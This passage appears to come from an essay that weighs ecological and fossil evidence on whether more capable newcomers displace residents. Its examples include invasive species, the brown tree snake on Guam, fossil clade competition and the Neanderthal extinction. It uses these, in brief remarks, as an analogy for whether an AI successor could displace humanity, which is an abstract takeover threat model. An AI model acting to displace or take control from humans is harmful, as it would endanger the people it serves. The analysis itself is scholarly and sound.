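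These totals combine predators, diseases and competitors, so they do not contradict Davis. Of the extinctions caused only by invaders, 91% were on islands, and about half of the species lost were molluscs, largely because of the rosy wolfsnail. Plants made up 9% of the invaders responsible, compared with 23% for mammals. Plants have therefore caused some extinctions, but far fewer than we would expect from the number of plants introduced if competition caused extinction as readily as predation.

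### Extinction debt and local losses

Davis's other explanation, that competition drives species extinct slowly, is harder to dismiss. An *extinction debt* is the set of extinctions that past changes have made inevitable but that have not happened yet. Peh and Bird argue that plants probably have a large one, since trees can live for centuries and seeds can lie dormant in the soil. In South Africa, several native shrubs have fewer seeds in the soil where introduced acacias have invaded, and in North America, an invasive honeysuckle reduces seed production in native forest herbs.

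People could easily mistake slow exclusion for coexistence. Suppose a competitor makes a population of one million shrink by 1% a year. After two centuries, about 134,000 individuals would remain, and a botanist would record the species as surviving. The last one would die after nearly 1,400 years. Affected birds along Guam's roadsides declined much faster, taking an average of 8.9 years to fall by 90%. At that rate, the same population would be down to one individual in about 53 years. Most of New Zealand's introduced plants arrived after European settlement began in the nineteenth century, so even inevitable extinctions might not have happened by the time the three were counted.

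However, we can't assume that extinction debt explains the gap between the extinctions ecologists expect and those they observe. A species whose seeds decline may level off rather than go extinct, because it may face less competition from its own kind as it becomes rare. Peh and Bird themselves say the time lags for plants are impossible to estimate. The best evidence for a large debt would be a series of extinctions among short-lived plants with few dormant seeds, since those should die out first.

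Debts can also spread beyond the species that a newcomer attacks. About 70% of Guam's tree species rely on birds to spread their seeds. Island Conservation (2025) reports that the loss of the birds has reduced seedling establishment in those trees by 61–92%, depending on the species. By killing the birds, the snake may eventually eliminate some of these trees, even though it doesn't eat them or compete with them.

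Counts of global extinctions also miss local displacement. Saipan and Rota, two islands near Guam, still have their birds, and red squirrels survive in Scotland and on the European mainland. Such species count as surviving worldwide, even though the newcomer has displaced them in the region where the two met. Humanity could not rely on a similar refuge if a successor could operate everywhere people live.

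The introductions therefore support the coexistence argument mainly where the newcomer only competes, its advantage is modest and the residents have places where they do better. There, most native plants have survived for one or two centuries, but some trees live longer than that. Some of the plants may be slowly dying out, but a displacement that takes centuries, rather than about a decade as with the birds on Guam, leaves time to reverse it if someone notices the decline and can still control the newcomer.

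## Ancestors, descendants and rival groups in the fossil record

Introduced species have had at most a few centuries to displace the resident species, and they did not descend from those residents. The fossil record covers hundreds of millions of years, long enough for even a slow displacement to finish. It also includes species that lived at the same time as their ancestors, so researchers can ask whether an ancestral species usually survives the origin of its descendant.

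### Whether ancestors outlive the origin of their descendants

A new species can arise in three ways. In budding, one population splits off and changes while the ancestral species continues. In bifurcation, the ancestral species splits into two species, both classified as new. In anagenesis, the whole ancestral population gradually changes until it counts as a different species. An ancestor can coexist with its descendant only after budding. In the other two cases, the ancestor disappears without being displaced, because its own offspring make up the new species.

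If fossils show that two species lived at the same time, the whole of one cannot have turned into the other, as *A new, transitional centrosaurine ceratopsid from the Upper Cretaceous Two Medicine Formation* explains in a discussion of horned dinosaurs. If their fossils never overlap in time, that is weaker evidence that the species did not coexist, because they may have lived together during a period that left no fossils of one of them.

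Living species provide clearer examples. The monkeyflower *Mimulus nasutus*, which mostly fertilises itself, budded off from central Californian populations of the widespread *M. guttatus*, and both species survive. *Speciation and Introgression between Mimulus nasutus and Mimulus guttatus* describes budding as common in monkeyflowers and other flowering plants. *Unveiling the diversification and dispersal of the Lewinskya firma complex*, a study of mosses, says biologists have also reported budding in vertebrates and in insects such as grasshoppers.

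The share of branching that counts as budding depends on how biologists define a species, so a single percentage would mean little. *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* points out that nearly all branching is budding under one common definition, but all of it is bifurcation under another, which ends a species whenever it splits. Researchers could therefore agree about every fossil and still disagree about whether any ancestor had survived.

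Rosenblum, Sarver and colleagues (2012), in *Goldilocks Meets Santa Rosalia*, propose that new species form quickly and often but almost never last. This would explain why short-term estimates of how fast species form are so much higher than long-term ones. On that view, an ancestor usually outlives its descendants.

Budding, in which an ancestor survives alongside its descendant species, supports the coexistence argument less than it might seem to. The new species often begins when a population adapts to a new habitat while the ancestor stays in the old one, so the two may compete little. Most new species also have no general advantage over their ancestors, so they do not count as more capable successors.

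### Hominins before modern humans

Hominins are humans and the extinct species more closely related to humans than to chimpanzees. They make a better test because several of them competed for similar foods and some had better tools or larger brains than others. The main early groups were *Australopithecus*, which walked upright but had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's; *Paranthropus*, which had massive jaws and teeth; and *Homo*, the genus that includes living people.

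van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, used 385 fossil records to estimate when each species began and ended. The oldest fossil of a species is almost always younger than the species itself, and the youngest fossil is older than its extinction, so they used statistical models to correct for the missing fossils. The corrections moved origins back by an average of 370,000 to 490,000 years and extinctions forward by 150,000 to 270,000 years. With these dates, three species outlived the origin of their supposed descendants. The table gives the overlap in each case, calculated from the published fossil dates and from the two models.

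| Ancestor and supposed descendant | Overlap by published fossil dates | Overlap by the models' average dates |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus anamensis* and *A. afarensis* | None: a gap of 200,000 years | 350,000 or 810,000 years |
| *Paranthropus aethiopicus* and *P. boisei* | None: one ends when the other begins | 920,000 or 1.3 million years |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 30,000 years | 760,000 or 820,000 years |

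Most of this overlap comes from the corrections. The models put the origin of *P. boisei* more than 800,000 years before the published date of its oldest fossil, and one extends *H. heidelbergensis* to about 20,000 years ago, some 80,000 years after its youngest fossil. The corrections are surely in the right direction, but their size is uncertain. The case that *A. anamensis* overlapped with *A. afarensis* is firmer than it appears from the table, because other researchers had already found separate evidence that the two lived at the same time.

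The evidence that more distant relatives overlapped does not depend on the models. By the published dates alone, *P. boisei*, *P. robustus*, *H. habilis* and *H. erectus* were all alive 1.8 million years ago, and *P. boisei* and *H. erectus* then shared East Africa for about half a million years. In 2024 Kevin Hatala and colleagues described footprints about 1.5 million years old near Lake Turkana in Kenya. Two kinds of hominin, probably *P. boisei* and *H. erectus*, had crossed the same muddy ground within hours or days of each other. In 2025 Brian Villmoare and colleagues reported teeth from Ledi-Geraru in Ethiopia that place *Homo* there 2.78 and 2.59 million years ago and an *Australopithecus* 2.63 million years ago.

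A mammal species lasts about a million years on average, so half a million years together is a long time. Different diets may have made this possible. van Holstein and Foley cite evidence that competition between *Homo* and *Paranthropus* in East Africa probably made their lower premolars evolve in different directions, as we would expect if each came to rely on foods the other used less. However, none of these pairs coexisted indefinitely, since only *Homo sapiens* is still alive of the 17 species in the study.

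It is harder to establish whether *Homo* caused the other extinctions. If hominins had competed strongly for a limited number of niches, extinction should have been most frequent when many species were alive. Van Holstein and Foley found no clear sign of this in *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus*, which is consistent with climate change having caused their extinctions. In *Homo* they found the opposite, that extinction was more frequent when fewer hominin species were alive. The probability of this result was above 99% in both models that corrected for missing fossils, but only 77% with the uncorrected dates. Van Holstein and Foley know of no other group with this pattern.

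One of van Holstein and Foley's explanations is that, more than once, a single inventive species replaced several others at about the same time. *H. erectus* may have done this to earlier members of *Homo*, and *H. sapiens* to the hominins of the last ice age, including the Neanderthals. Another explanation is that changes in climate killed several species together. Van Holstein and Foley did not test competition directly against climate, and the pattern in *Homo* is based on only six extinct species. The pattern is a reason to suspect displacement within *Homo*, but it doesn't show which species displaced which.

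New species of *Homo* also seem to have formed more often when more hominin species were alive, though the evidence is weaker, with probabilities of 78% and 84% in the two corrected models. Repeated migration could explain this. If some populations moved into new regions and became new species while the original populations stayed, the number of species would rise without any of them having to share a niche.

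*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* attributes much of the growth in hominin brains to gradual change within species, which involved no meeting between a successor and a predecessor. In those cases, the less intelligent population disappeared because its descendants became more intelligent. A biological population whose successor is a machine cannot disappear this way.

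### How researchers test for displacement

Most fossil evidence about competition concerns groups of related species, or clades, because clades last long enough to leave many fossils. Palaeontologists used to assume that when one clade declined as a similar one expanded, the newer clade had outcompeted the older one. Researchers now look for several kinds of evidence to distinguish competitive displacement from opportunistic replacement.

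If a successor displaced its predecessor, the two should overlap in time, with the predecessor dwindling as the successor expands. They must also have lived in the same regions and used similar resources. In an opportunistic replacement, the successor expands only after the predecessor has collapsed. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*, a study of meat-eating dogs, notes that overlapping rises and falls alone are not enough to infer competition.

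A stronger test asks whether the number of species in one clade predicts how quickly another gains and loses species. Silvestro, Pires and colleagues, in *Bayesian estimation of multiple clade competition from fossil data*, describe a model that does this for several clades at once. For the rate at which clade *i* forms new species, the formula is:

λᵢ(t) = λᵢ × (1 − Σⱼ gᵢⱼ δⱼ(t)), or zero if the result is negative

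Here λᵢ is clade *i*'s rate when nothing interferes with it, δⱼ(t) is the number of species in clade *j* at time *t*, and gᵢⱼ is the effect of each of those species on clade *i*. If each species of cat reduces the rate at which dogs form new species by 3%, ten species of cat reduce it by 30%. The model estimates effects on extinction similarly. It estimates the effect of cats on dogs separately from the effect of dogs on cats, so it can detect one-sided competition. An effect counts as real if its probability exceeds 50%. This threshold is lenient, but in simulations the method recovered the true interactions across a wide range of scenarios.

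A correlation of this kind can still mislead if something else, such as a change in climate, affected both clades. Strotz and Lieberman (2023) argue in *The end of the line* that to prove competition caused an extinction, researchers need measurements of the traits that mattered for survival, evidence that the competitors used the same resources in the same places, a nearly complete history of the extinct group, and grounds for ruling out every other cause. They doubt that any fossil clade meets all four requirements, so they studied steam locomotives, whose competitors and fate are well documented.

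Their data covered about 16,000 locomotive designs from 1829 to 1964. Average pulling force showed no clear trend until 1881, when the first electric tramway in a major city opened, and then climbed steeply. Electric trains were taking over light suburban work, while demand grew for fast and heavy trains that steam could still pull. The most powerful engines reached physical limits, because couplings broke under the strain and some engines barely fitted through tunnels. From the 1920s, cars took passengers away from steam trains, and after 1945 diesel engines took over most of the remaining work. Steam locomotives lasted for decades alongside their rivals by specialising, until those rivals could do all of their work.

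Strotz and Lieberman suggest that competition may eliminate a whole group only when the two groups use nearly all the same resources and the older one cannot move into another niche. This agrees with the laboratory theory of competitive exclusion. Locomotives differ from animals, however, in that railway companies decided which engines to build, so a small cost advantage could end production of the more expensive kind.

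### Benton's count of tetrapod families

In 1996 the palaeontologist Michael Benton estimated how often competition could have caused replacement among tetrapods, the four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants, such as snakes and whales. He concluded that fewer than 26% of 840 tetrapod families, and probably fewer than 13%, were candidates for competitive replacement.

According to the University of Bristol's *Fossil tetrapod families*, Benton classified each family in the analysis by region, diet, habitat and size (under 15 centimetres from snout to vent, between 15 centimetres and 1.5 metres, or larger). The count excluded families with a single species. In *Replacement events among tetrapods*, an abstract on related work, Benton and Storrs write that a competitive explanation required, at minimum, that a new family overlap in time with a potential competitor of the same kind or follow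 soon after it. Only about 5% of the cases they analysed could have involved competition, including rodents replacing multituberculates (an older group of mammals with a similar way of life) and mosasaurs (large marine lizards) replacing the dolphin-shaped ichthyosaurs.

Under these criteria the percentages are upper bounds, because families can match in every category without competing. Two medium-sized, insect-eating families on the same continent might hunt different insects in different forests, or one might have died out in a drought just before the other arrived. Closer study could remove such pairs from the list.

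The criteria can also miss displacement. A family survives in the data if a single species survives, so it can lose nearly all its species to a competitor without disappearing. The brown tree snake eliminated most of Guam's native birds, but every family those birds belonged to survives elsewhere. Benton also designed his categories to find competitors. A predator and its prey rarely have the same diet, so a count of matching families leaves out most extinctions by hunting, as well as most by disease or loss of habitat.

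Benton's percentages also don't measure how often predecessors survived the arrival of a more capable successor with a similar way of life, which is what matters for coexistence. Most new families appeared where no similar family was already living, so they had no predecessor to displace. Competitive replacement could therefore be rare overall even if more capable successors usually replaced the predecessors they did encounter.

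Researchers also dispute whether tetrapods kept expanding into empty niches. Benson, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Near-Stasis in the Long-Term Diversification of Mesozoic Tetrapods*, argue that diversity on land changed little for long periods during the age of dinosaurs. Close, Benson and colleagues (2020), in *The apparent exponential radiation of Phanerozoic land vertebrates is an artefact*, attribute the apparent later surge in diversity to uneven fossil sampling. If the number of species stayed roughly level, new groups must often have replaced old ones. Replacement would then be more common than Benton supposed, but we still wouldn't know how much of it was displacement.

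### Brachiopods and bivalves

The best-known supposed displacement is that of brachiopods by bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels. Brachiopods are shelled animals that look like clams and, like many clams, filter food from the water. They dominated the seabed until the Permian-Triassic mass extinction, about 252 million years ago. Bivalves became far more diverse afterwards, and many palaeontologists concluded that they had outcompeted the brachiopods.

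Stephen Jay Gould and Bradford Calloway challenged this in 1980. They argued that brachiopods and bivalves had little effect on each other. In their account, the two groups followed similar paths until the mass extinction, which hit brachiopods harder and left bivalves in the lead.

Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, tested whether bivalves caused the brachiopods' decline, using more than 330,000 fossil records covering 3,427 genera of brachiopods and 2,484 of bivalves. During the end-Permian mass extinction, brachiopods died out at almost twice the rate of bivalves and lost several entire orders. The orders that survived or arose later did not steadily decline. By the Middle to Late Jurassic, about 90 million years later, they were as diverse as they had been in the Permian.

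New brachiopod genera appeared less often when there were many bivalves, which looks like competition, but so did new bivalve genera. Guo and colleagues attribute both patterns to recovery after mass extinctions, when few genera of either group were left and new ones appeared quickly. The correlation disappeared in long intervals without a mass extinction. Heat explains the brachiopods' slow recovery better than competition does. Bivalves diversified immediately after the extinction in exceptionally warm seas, while brachiopods recovered about two million years later, mainly as the water cooled.

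Researchers disagree about whether bivalves and brachiopods affected each other. Lee Hsiang Liow and colleagues reported in 2015 that bivalve extinction rates helped to predict when new brachiopods would appear, as if the loss of bivalves had made room for them. Guo and colleagues reply that the rates of both groups rose and fell together, so mass extinctions could have produced the link. Individuals can certainly compete. In cage experiments, mussels increased the death rate of brachiopods, especially when predators were absent. But such encounters were evidently too rare or too local to have much effect on the whole group, and brachiopods still live in the sea.

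### Bryozoans

Bryozoans are tiny animals that live in colonies, many of which form crusts on rocks and shells. Their fossils provide unusually direct evidence of competition, because one colony can grow over another and both can fossilise in that position. Cheilostomes usually overgrow cyclostomes, an older type of bryozoan, when their colonies meet.

Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021), in *When fossil clades 'compete'*, compiled 40,190 records of fossil bryozoans from the last 150 million years. Cheilostomes became the majority of species in the average local community 85 to 75 million years ago, and overtook cyclostomes in number of genera worldwide slightly later, 77 to 69 million years ago. If cheilostomes had displaced cyclostomes, a faster appearance of new cheilostomes should have been followed by fewer new cyclostomes or more cyclostome extinctions. In both comparisons, a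 model with no relationship between the two rates fitted the data better.

The researchers did find moderate evidence that high extinction rates in one group tended to go with high rates in the other. They also found weak evidence that more new cyclostomes appeared after cheilostome losses, which might mean that cheilostomes were holding them back. Neither result fits a simple takeover by cheilostomes. Cyclostomes lost most of the direct contests for tens of millions of years, yet their worldwide diversity did not go into lasting decline.

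The survival of cyclostomes is one of the best fossil examples of coexistence with a stronger competitor. They may have survived because they reproduce or settle in ways that avoid many contests. A stronger colony can take over the rock it reaches, but it can't stop its rivals from settling on other rocks. Larvae of brachiopods and bivalves also settle largely by chance, and Guo and colleagues suggest that this allows many species to coexist whatever their competitive ability.

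### North American dogs

The dog family provides stronger evidence of displacement. It appeared in North America about 40 million years ago and produced three subfamilies. Two are now extinct, the Hesperocyoninae and the Borophaginae (bone-crushing dogs). The surviving subfamily, the Caninae, includes wolves, foxes and domestic dogs.

Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues (2015), in *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids*, concluded that competition from other carnivores drove the two lost dog subfamilies to extinction by raising their extinction rates and suppressing the formation of new species. They found that competition mattered more than climate or changes in body size. They used about 1,500 fossil records of 120 dog species and 744 records of 115 species from five other families (Alisson 2015, *Competition for resources caused extinction of canid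 lineages*).

As the bone-crushing dogs grew larger, they became more like the Hesperocyoninae, whose extinction rate rose between 20 and 10 million years ago. Cats arriving from Eurasia then added to the pressure on both groups. Cats reduced the survival of ancient dogs, but dogs had no such effect on cats. *Competition from the ancestors of cats drove the extinction of many species* (2015) suggests that cats were the more efficient predators. Tiago Quental, one of the researchers, told Alisson that the Caninae apparently escaped the effect of cats, and the team assumes that ecological differences protected them.

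The cats' role is somewhat uncertain because estimates of when they arrived differ. Alisson puts their arrival at about 20 million years ago, but *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* puts it at about 10 million. If the later date is right, cats arrived too late to explain the rise in extinctions among the Hesperocyoninae. They could still have harmed the bone-crushing dogs, which lasted until about 4 million years ago.

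Quental and others later measured competition more directly in *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation* (Graciotti, Porto and colleagues, 2025). They checked which dog species lived in the same places and how similar they were in body size and teeth. Competition slowed the formation of new species early in the family's history, but they found no link between its intensity and extinction. This counts against the claim that dogs drove other dogs extinct. The claim about cats remains open because the study measured competition only among dogs.

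A 2024 study, *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species*, did not find support for a similar case of competition in South America. Competition had seemed an obvious cause of extinction among the sparassodonts, native pouched mammals that included a sabre-toothed form. Their extinctions were rising when placental carnivores with similar bodies, such as members of the dog and cat families, arrived from the north between 9 and 3 million years ago.

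### Why established groups often hold out

A species that arrives first can hold off even a challenger that would win on equal terms, an advantage palaeontologists call incumbency. In the two-species equations, a newcomer cannot spread if the established species limits the newcomer more than it limits itself. If each species limits the other more than itself, whichever arrived first keeps the other out. The incumbent then loses its place mainly when something other than the challenger removes it, such as a mass extinction. Mammals are the standard example. They lived alongside dinosaurs for more than 100 million years but produced very large land species only after the large dinosaurs had gone.

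Incumbency explains why opportunistic replacement is common, but it does not always prevent newcomers from expanding. Guo and colleagues found that brachiopods diversified again in the Triassic and Jurassic, even though bivalves were already well established. This is evidence against the hypothesis that bivalves took over the space brachiopods left after mass extinctions and then kept them out.

It also protects only against newcomers that cannot increase when rare. The brown tree snake population on Guam started with very few individuals but multiplied because the resident birds did nothing to limit it. Even many cases of incumbents holding out against roughly equal rivals are therefore weak evidence of how an incumbent would fare against a much stronger successor.

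### Displacements too fast for fossils to record

Even a large fossil data set can miss a rapid displacement. Lidgard and colleagues divided 150 million years into 33 intervals averaging about 4.5 million years each. A displacement that took 1,000 years would fill about 0.02% of one interval. Guo and colleagues used finer divisions where they could, but kept many records whose ages were uncertain by up to 10 million years.

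At that resolution, the collapse of Guam's birds would look instantaneous. The last bird fossils and the first snake fossils might appear in the same layer, or gaps in preservation might make the birds seem to disappear before the snake arrived. A palaeontologist could then mistake the displacement for an opportunistic replacement, or blame a change in climate that happened at about the same time. The statistical tests have the same weakness, since they can detect displacement only if one group rises while the other is still declining.

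The fossil studies are therefore good evidence against the idea that better competitors usually displace similar groups gradually over millions of years. They are much weaker evidence about successors that spread across a continent within a few centuries. Radiocarbon dating can often determine the age of a bone from roughly the last 50,000 years to within a few centuries, so researchers can compare when people arrived in a region with when other species disappeared from it.

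## Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals, a sister lineage of *Homo sapiens*, lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years before dying out about 40,000 years ago. That is recent enough for radiocarbon dating to work and for DNA to survive in some of their bones. Both populations hunted large animals and made stone tools, and they could have children together. Their contact is the best-documented case of two highly intelligent populations meeting, but researchers still disagree about why only one survived. Sahlins and Osborne (2026) point out in *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties* that theories of the extinction often reflect the fears of the society that produced them. The same bias could affect arguments that use Neanderthals to predict what AI will do.

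### When the two populations met

*Homo sapiens* entered Neanderthal territory long before the final spread into Europe. Neanderthals received DNA from relatives of early modern humans about 200,000 years ago, according to *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (2026). In the Levant, the land along the eastern Mediterranean, *H. sapiens* remains go back at least 120,000 years, and the two populations may have overlapped there for tens of thousands of years. The lineages behind these early incursions died out while Neanderthals survived, so the outcome of early contact did not predict the Neanderthals' later disappearance.

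The final spread of *H. sapiens* reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago, and some of the groups involved also failed to establish lasting populations. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) analysed DNA from people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia. They belonged to one small population, with perhaps 300 breeding members, that left no detectable descendants. Early *H. sapiens* individuals from Ust'-Ishim in Siberia and Oase in Romania also contributed little or no ancestry to later populations.

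The length of the overlap between Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* depends on the area. In 2014 Thomas Higham and colleagues estimated that Neanderthals had disappeared across Europe by 41,000 to 39,000 years ago, after overlapping with *H. sapiens* for 2,600 to 5,400 years. Using the older dates for *H. sapiens*, Sümer and colleagues put the overlap in Europe at 5,000 years or more. But two populations can live on the same continent without living near each other. For France and northern Spain, Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022) estimated a shorter overlap of 1,400 to 2,900 years, using a statistical method that allows for undiscovered remains.

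Replacement also happened at different times in different places. *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* reports that in northern Spain the Mousterian, a toolmaking tradition associated with Neanderthals, ended at least 45,100 years ago. The tools usually attributed to *H. sapiens* appeared there between 43,300 and 40,500 years ago. These tools overlapped in time only with the Châtelperronian, a later tradition that many archaeologists also attribute to Neanderthals. In central Portugal, *The early Aurignacian dispersal of modern humans into westernmost Eurasia* leaves open whether the two populations overlapped, because that depends on disputed dates from one cave. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* dates the last Neanderthals of southern Iberia to about 36,000 years ago, and *H. sapiens* had not colonised the region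 before then. If that date is right, Neanderthals lasted longest where *H. sapiens* arrived last, as we would expect if *H. sapiens* displaced them.

Two studies from 2024 agree closely on when Neanderthals and modern humans interbred. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 300 ancient and modern genomes and attributed the vast majority of their Neanderthal DNA to a single period between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Sümer and colleagues used the length of the Neanderthal segments in the Ranis and Zlatý kůň genomes. Such segments get shorter over the generations, so long ones indicate recent mixing. Their lengths suggested that the mixing took place 56 to 98 generations before these individuals lived, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years per generation. Adding that to the radiocarbon date of one Ranis individual gives 49,000 to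 45,000 years ago.

### How much their niches overlapped

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined the locations of archaeological sites with simulations of the ancient climate to estimate where Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* could each live. They found that the two used similar niches. During one mild phase, the Neanderthal range in south-western Europe shrank southwards even though the climate further north still suited them, which Banks and colleagues attributed to competition from the expanding *H. sapiens*. However, most Neanderthals are now thought to have disappeared before that phase began, and it ended about 36,000 years ago, so this part of the argument relies on contested evidence that some survived later in Iberia.

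Evidence about food points the same way but has similar problems. *Neanderthals versus Modern Humans* used isotopes, chemical traces of diet preserved in bone, as evidence that Neanderthals and modern humans competed for food. It assumed that they had coexisted in Europe for at least 15,000 years, about three times the current minimum estimate. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* estimated how many plant-eating animals each region could support, and found that these numbers help explain when Neanderthals disappeared and how long they overlapped with *H. sapiens*. That makes sense if both depended on the same herds, though the animal numbers are only estimates based on plant growth.

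Neanderthal and *H. sapiens* tools differ less clearly than archaeologists once assumed. Archaeologists cannot tell apart the tools that the two populations made in the Levant before the final replacement. In northern Europe, they were unsure who had made one group of tools until DNA showed it was *H. sapiens*, so some older comparisons may have credited tools to the wrong population.

Eating similar food in similar places suggests high niche overlap, but it doesn't show how strongly each population limited the other, which the exclusion equations require. Estimates of the Neanderthal population range from 5,000 to 70,000 across their whole territory, and many groups may therefore rarely have met a modern human. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) also cites research on how living hunter-gatherers avoid competing with one another.

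### What is known about differences in ability

Researchers have proposed many advantages for *H. sapiens*, including better hunting methods, a broader diet, larger social networks, language and symbolic thought. Much of the evidence for these advantages comes from Europe during and after the replacement, when populations grew, tools became more varied and art became much more common.

That evidence does not show that Neanderthals were simply less intelligent than modern humans. In *Neandertal Demise*, Villa and Roebroeks (2014) reviewed the archaeological evidence for modern human superiority and rejected such superiority as an explanation for the extinction. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* cites growing evidence that Neanderthals had varied diets, complex technology and symbolic behavior, and that they grew up at about the same pace as *H. sapiens*.

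In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) argue that if superior culture had carried *H. sapiens* out of Africa, archaeologists should find a continuous trail of it from Africa through the Levant to Europe, but no clear trail exists. They add that the full set of new behaviours appeared in Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years later. They suggest that the meeting of the two populations, and the move into unfamiliar places, may have caused the cultural change.

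They do not conclude that the populations were equal. Differences in anatomy and genes very probably affected survival, and some may have favoured Neanderthals, who had long been adapting to European climates and diseases. Nobody knows which population had the advantage overall. The Neanderthals' disappearance is therefore poor evidence either that greater intelligence brings control over other species or that a resident population is safe as long as it is roughly as intelligent as the newcomer.

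### Models in which *Homo sapiens* had an advantage

Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* moving across Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. The two populations competed for the same food and interbred at a low rate. Timmermann could switch each process on or off and compare the outcome with the archaeological and genetic evidence. The simulated Neanderthals disappeared realistically only when *H. sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

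This is good evidence that, in a model of this kind, climate and interbreeding are not enough to explain the disappearance. It is weaker evidence about what the advantage was, because Timmermann did not model its source. The IBS Center for Climate Physics, which Timmermann directs, lists better hunting, resistance to disease and higher fertility as possibilities. Only better hunting is a difference in skill. The result also depends on the assumption that both populations ate the same food.

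A model published in 2016 by William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki shows how such an advantage could have grown. It adds a level of culture for each population to the standard competition equations. In the model, a more advanced culture allows an area to support more people, and more people can develop and maintain a more advanced culture. With a large enough cultural lead, even a small group of *H. sapiens* could overcome a larger resident population of Neanderthals, because the lead would widen as *H. sapiens* grew in number and the Neanderthals declined. This could happen even if the two populations had the same capacity to learn.

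Chesson's condition assumes a fixed fitness ratio, but here the ratio grows during the competition. The main weakness of this explanation is that nobody can measure a prehistoric population's level of culture, so the size of the initial lead is an assumption. Neanderthals might also have copied useful techniques from their neighbours, which would have narrowed the gap.

### Small numbers and inbreeding

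Vaesen and colleagues asked whether Neanderthals could have died out without any competitor. They gave simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers and followed populations of 50 to 5,000 people for up to 10,000 years. Inbreeding by itself put only the populations of 50 at risk of extinction, even when the simulations used the highest estimate of harmful genes in modern humans.

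Allee effects were more dangerous. These are the problems that animals have when their numbers are low, such as difficulty in finding mates or too few helpers to hunt and raise children. Vaesen and colleagues included only the effect on breeding:

Share of women giving birth each year = 0.33 × N / (N + A)

N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. With no Allee effect, a third of women give birth in any year, so each has a child about every three years. In a population of 1,000, all ten simulated runs ended in extinction once A reached 301. At that value, only about a quarter of women give birth each year, so each has a child about every four years. That interval is within the range for living hunter-gatherers, who average between 2.3 and 5.4 years between births.

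If some living peoples persist with birth intervals longer than four years, the threshold for extinction must depend heavily on the death rates in the model. Neanderthals lived in small numbers for more than 300,000 years, then died out soon after *H. sapiens* arrived. Vaesen and colleagues argue that a small population can survive for a very long time and then die out through a run of bad luck. That is possible, but it would make the timing of the extinction a coincidence.

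Their other suggestion fits the timing better. Newcomers who settled between Neanderthal groups could have cut them off from each other, making it harder for them to find mates or recover from a bad year. *H. sapiens* would then have displaced Neanderthals without taking their food or fighting them. RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales* (2026) reports a study that similarly concluded that the spread of *H. sapiens* may have hindered the recovery of Neanderthal populations and the connections between groups.

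New DNA evidence has weakened the case for inbreeding as a general cause. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports on 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. Their DNA showed almost no sign of mating between close relatives, even first cousins. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, told Day that the population "does not seem to be dying out". However, skeletal abnormalities at El Sidrón in Spain suggest that inbreeding did harm some groups.

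A population can avoid mating between close relatives and still have little genetic diversity. *What Killed the Neanderthals?* (Kuta, 2026) reports that most Neanderthals of the last 20,000 years before the extinction came from one lineage and had very similar DNA. However, the newcomers also showed some signs of a small population. Long stretches of identical DNA from both parents made up about 5% of one Ranis genome and 7% of the Zlatý kůň genome, compared with 7% for a Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia. The Ranis population disappeared, but *H. sapiens* had other populations to replace it.

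### Migration and chance

In Kolodny and Feldman's model, neither Neanderthals nor modern humans have an advantage, but only modern humans can be replenished from outside Europe. Europe holds a fixed number of bands. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another randomly chosen band usually takes over its territory. Occasionally, a band of modern humans from Africa has a chance to take it instead.

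Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands. The descendants of a single *H. sapiens* band that settles there have only about a 1% chance of eventually occupying every territory. But if they fail, another band can follow. After 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 63%, and after 500 it is over 99%. Once the last Neanderthal band died, no others could arrive to replace it, so with migration only into Europe, Neanderthal extinction was certain in the long run. When Kolodny and Feldman allowed migration both ways, *H. sapiens* still usually replaced the Neanderthals if Africa supported many more people.

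They then checked whether chance could have worked quickly enough. Assuming 12,000 years of coexistence and 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject the model only if each territory changed hands less than once in about 500 years. Recent dating makes this test harder to pass, because if the overlap lasted 5,000 years, each territory would have to change hands about every 200 years for the same total number of turnovers. That is still possible, but the much shorter regional overlap in France and northern Spain is harder to attribute to chance alone.

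The model assumes that neither population was superior, but they still competed for space because bands of either could take over the same territories. On this account, *H. sapiens* displaced Neanderthals mainly because migrants kept arriving from its larger population elsewhere.

### Climate

Neanderthals disappeared while the climate was swinging abruptly between cold and mild. At sites across western Eurasia, layers with no human remains or tools often separate the last Neanderthals from the first *H. sapiens*. This suggests that in some places cold, dry periods emptied the land and *H. sapiens* moved in afterwards, which would be opportunistic replacement.

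Climate is a less convincing explanation for the whole extinction, because Neanderthals had survived more severe climate changes before. Timmermann found that rapid climate shifts mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but were not a major cause of the extinction overall.

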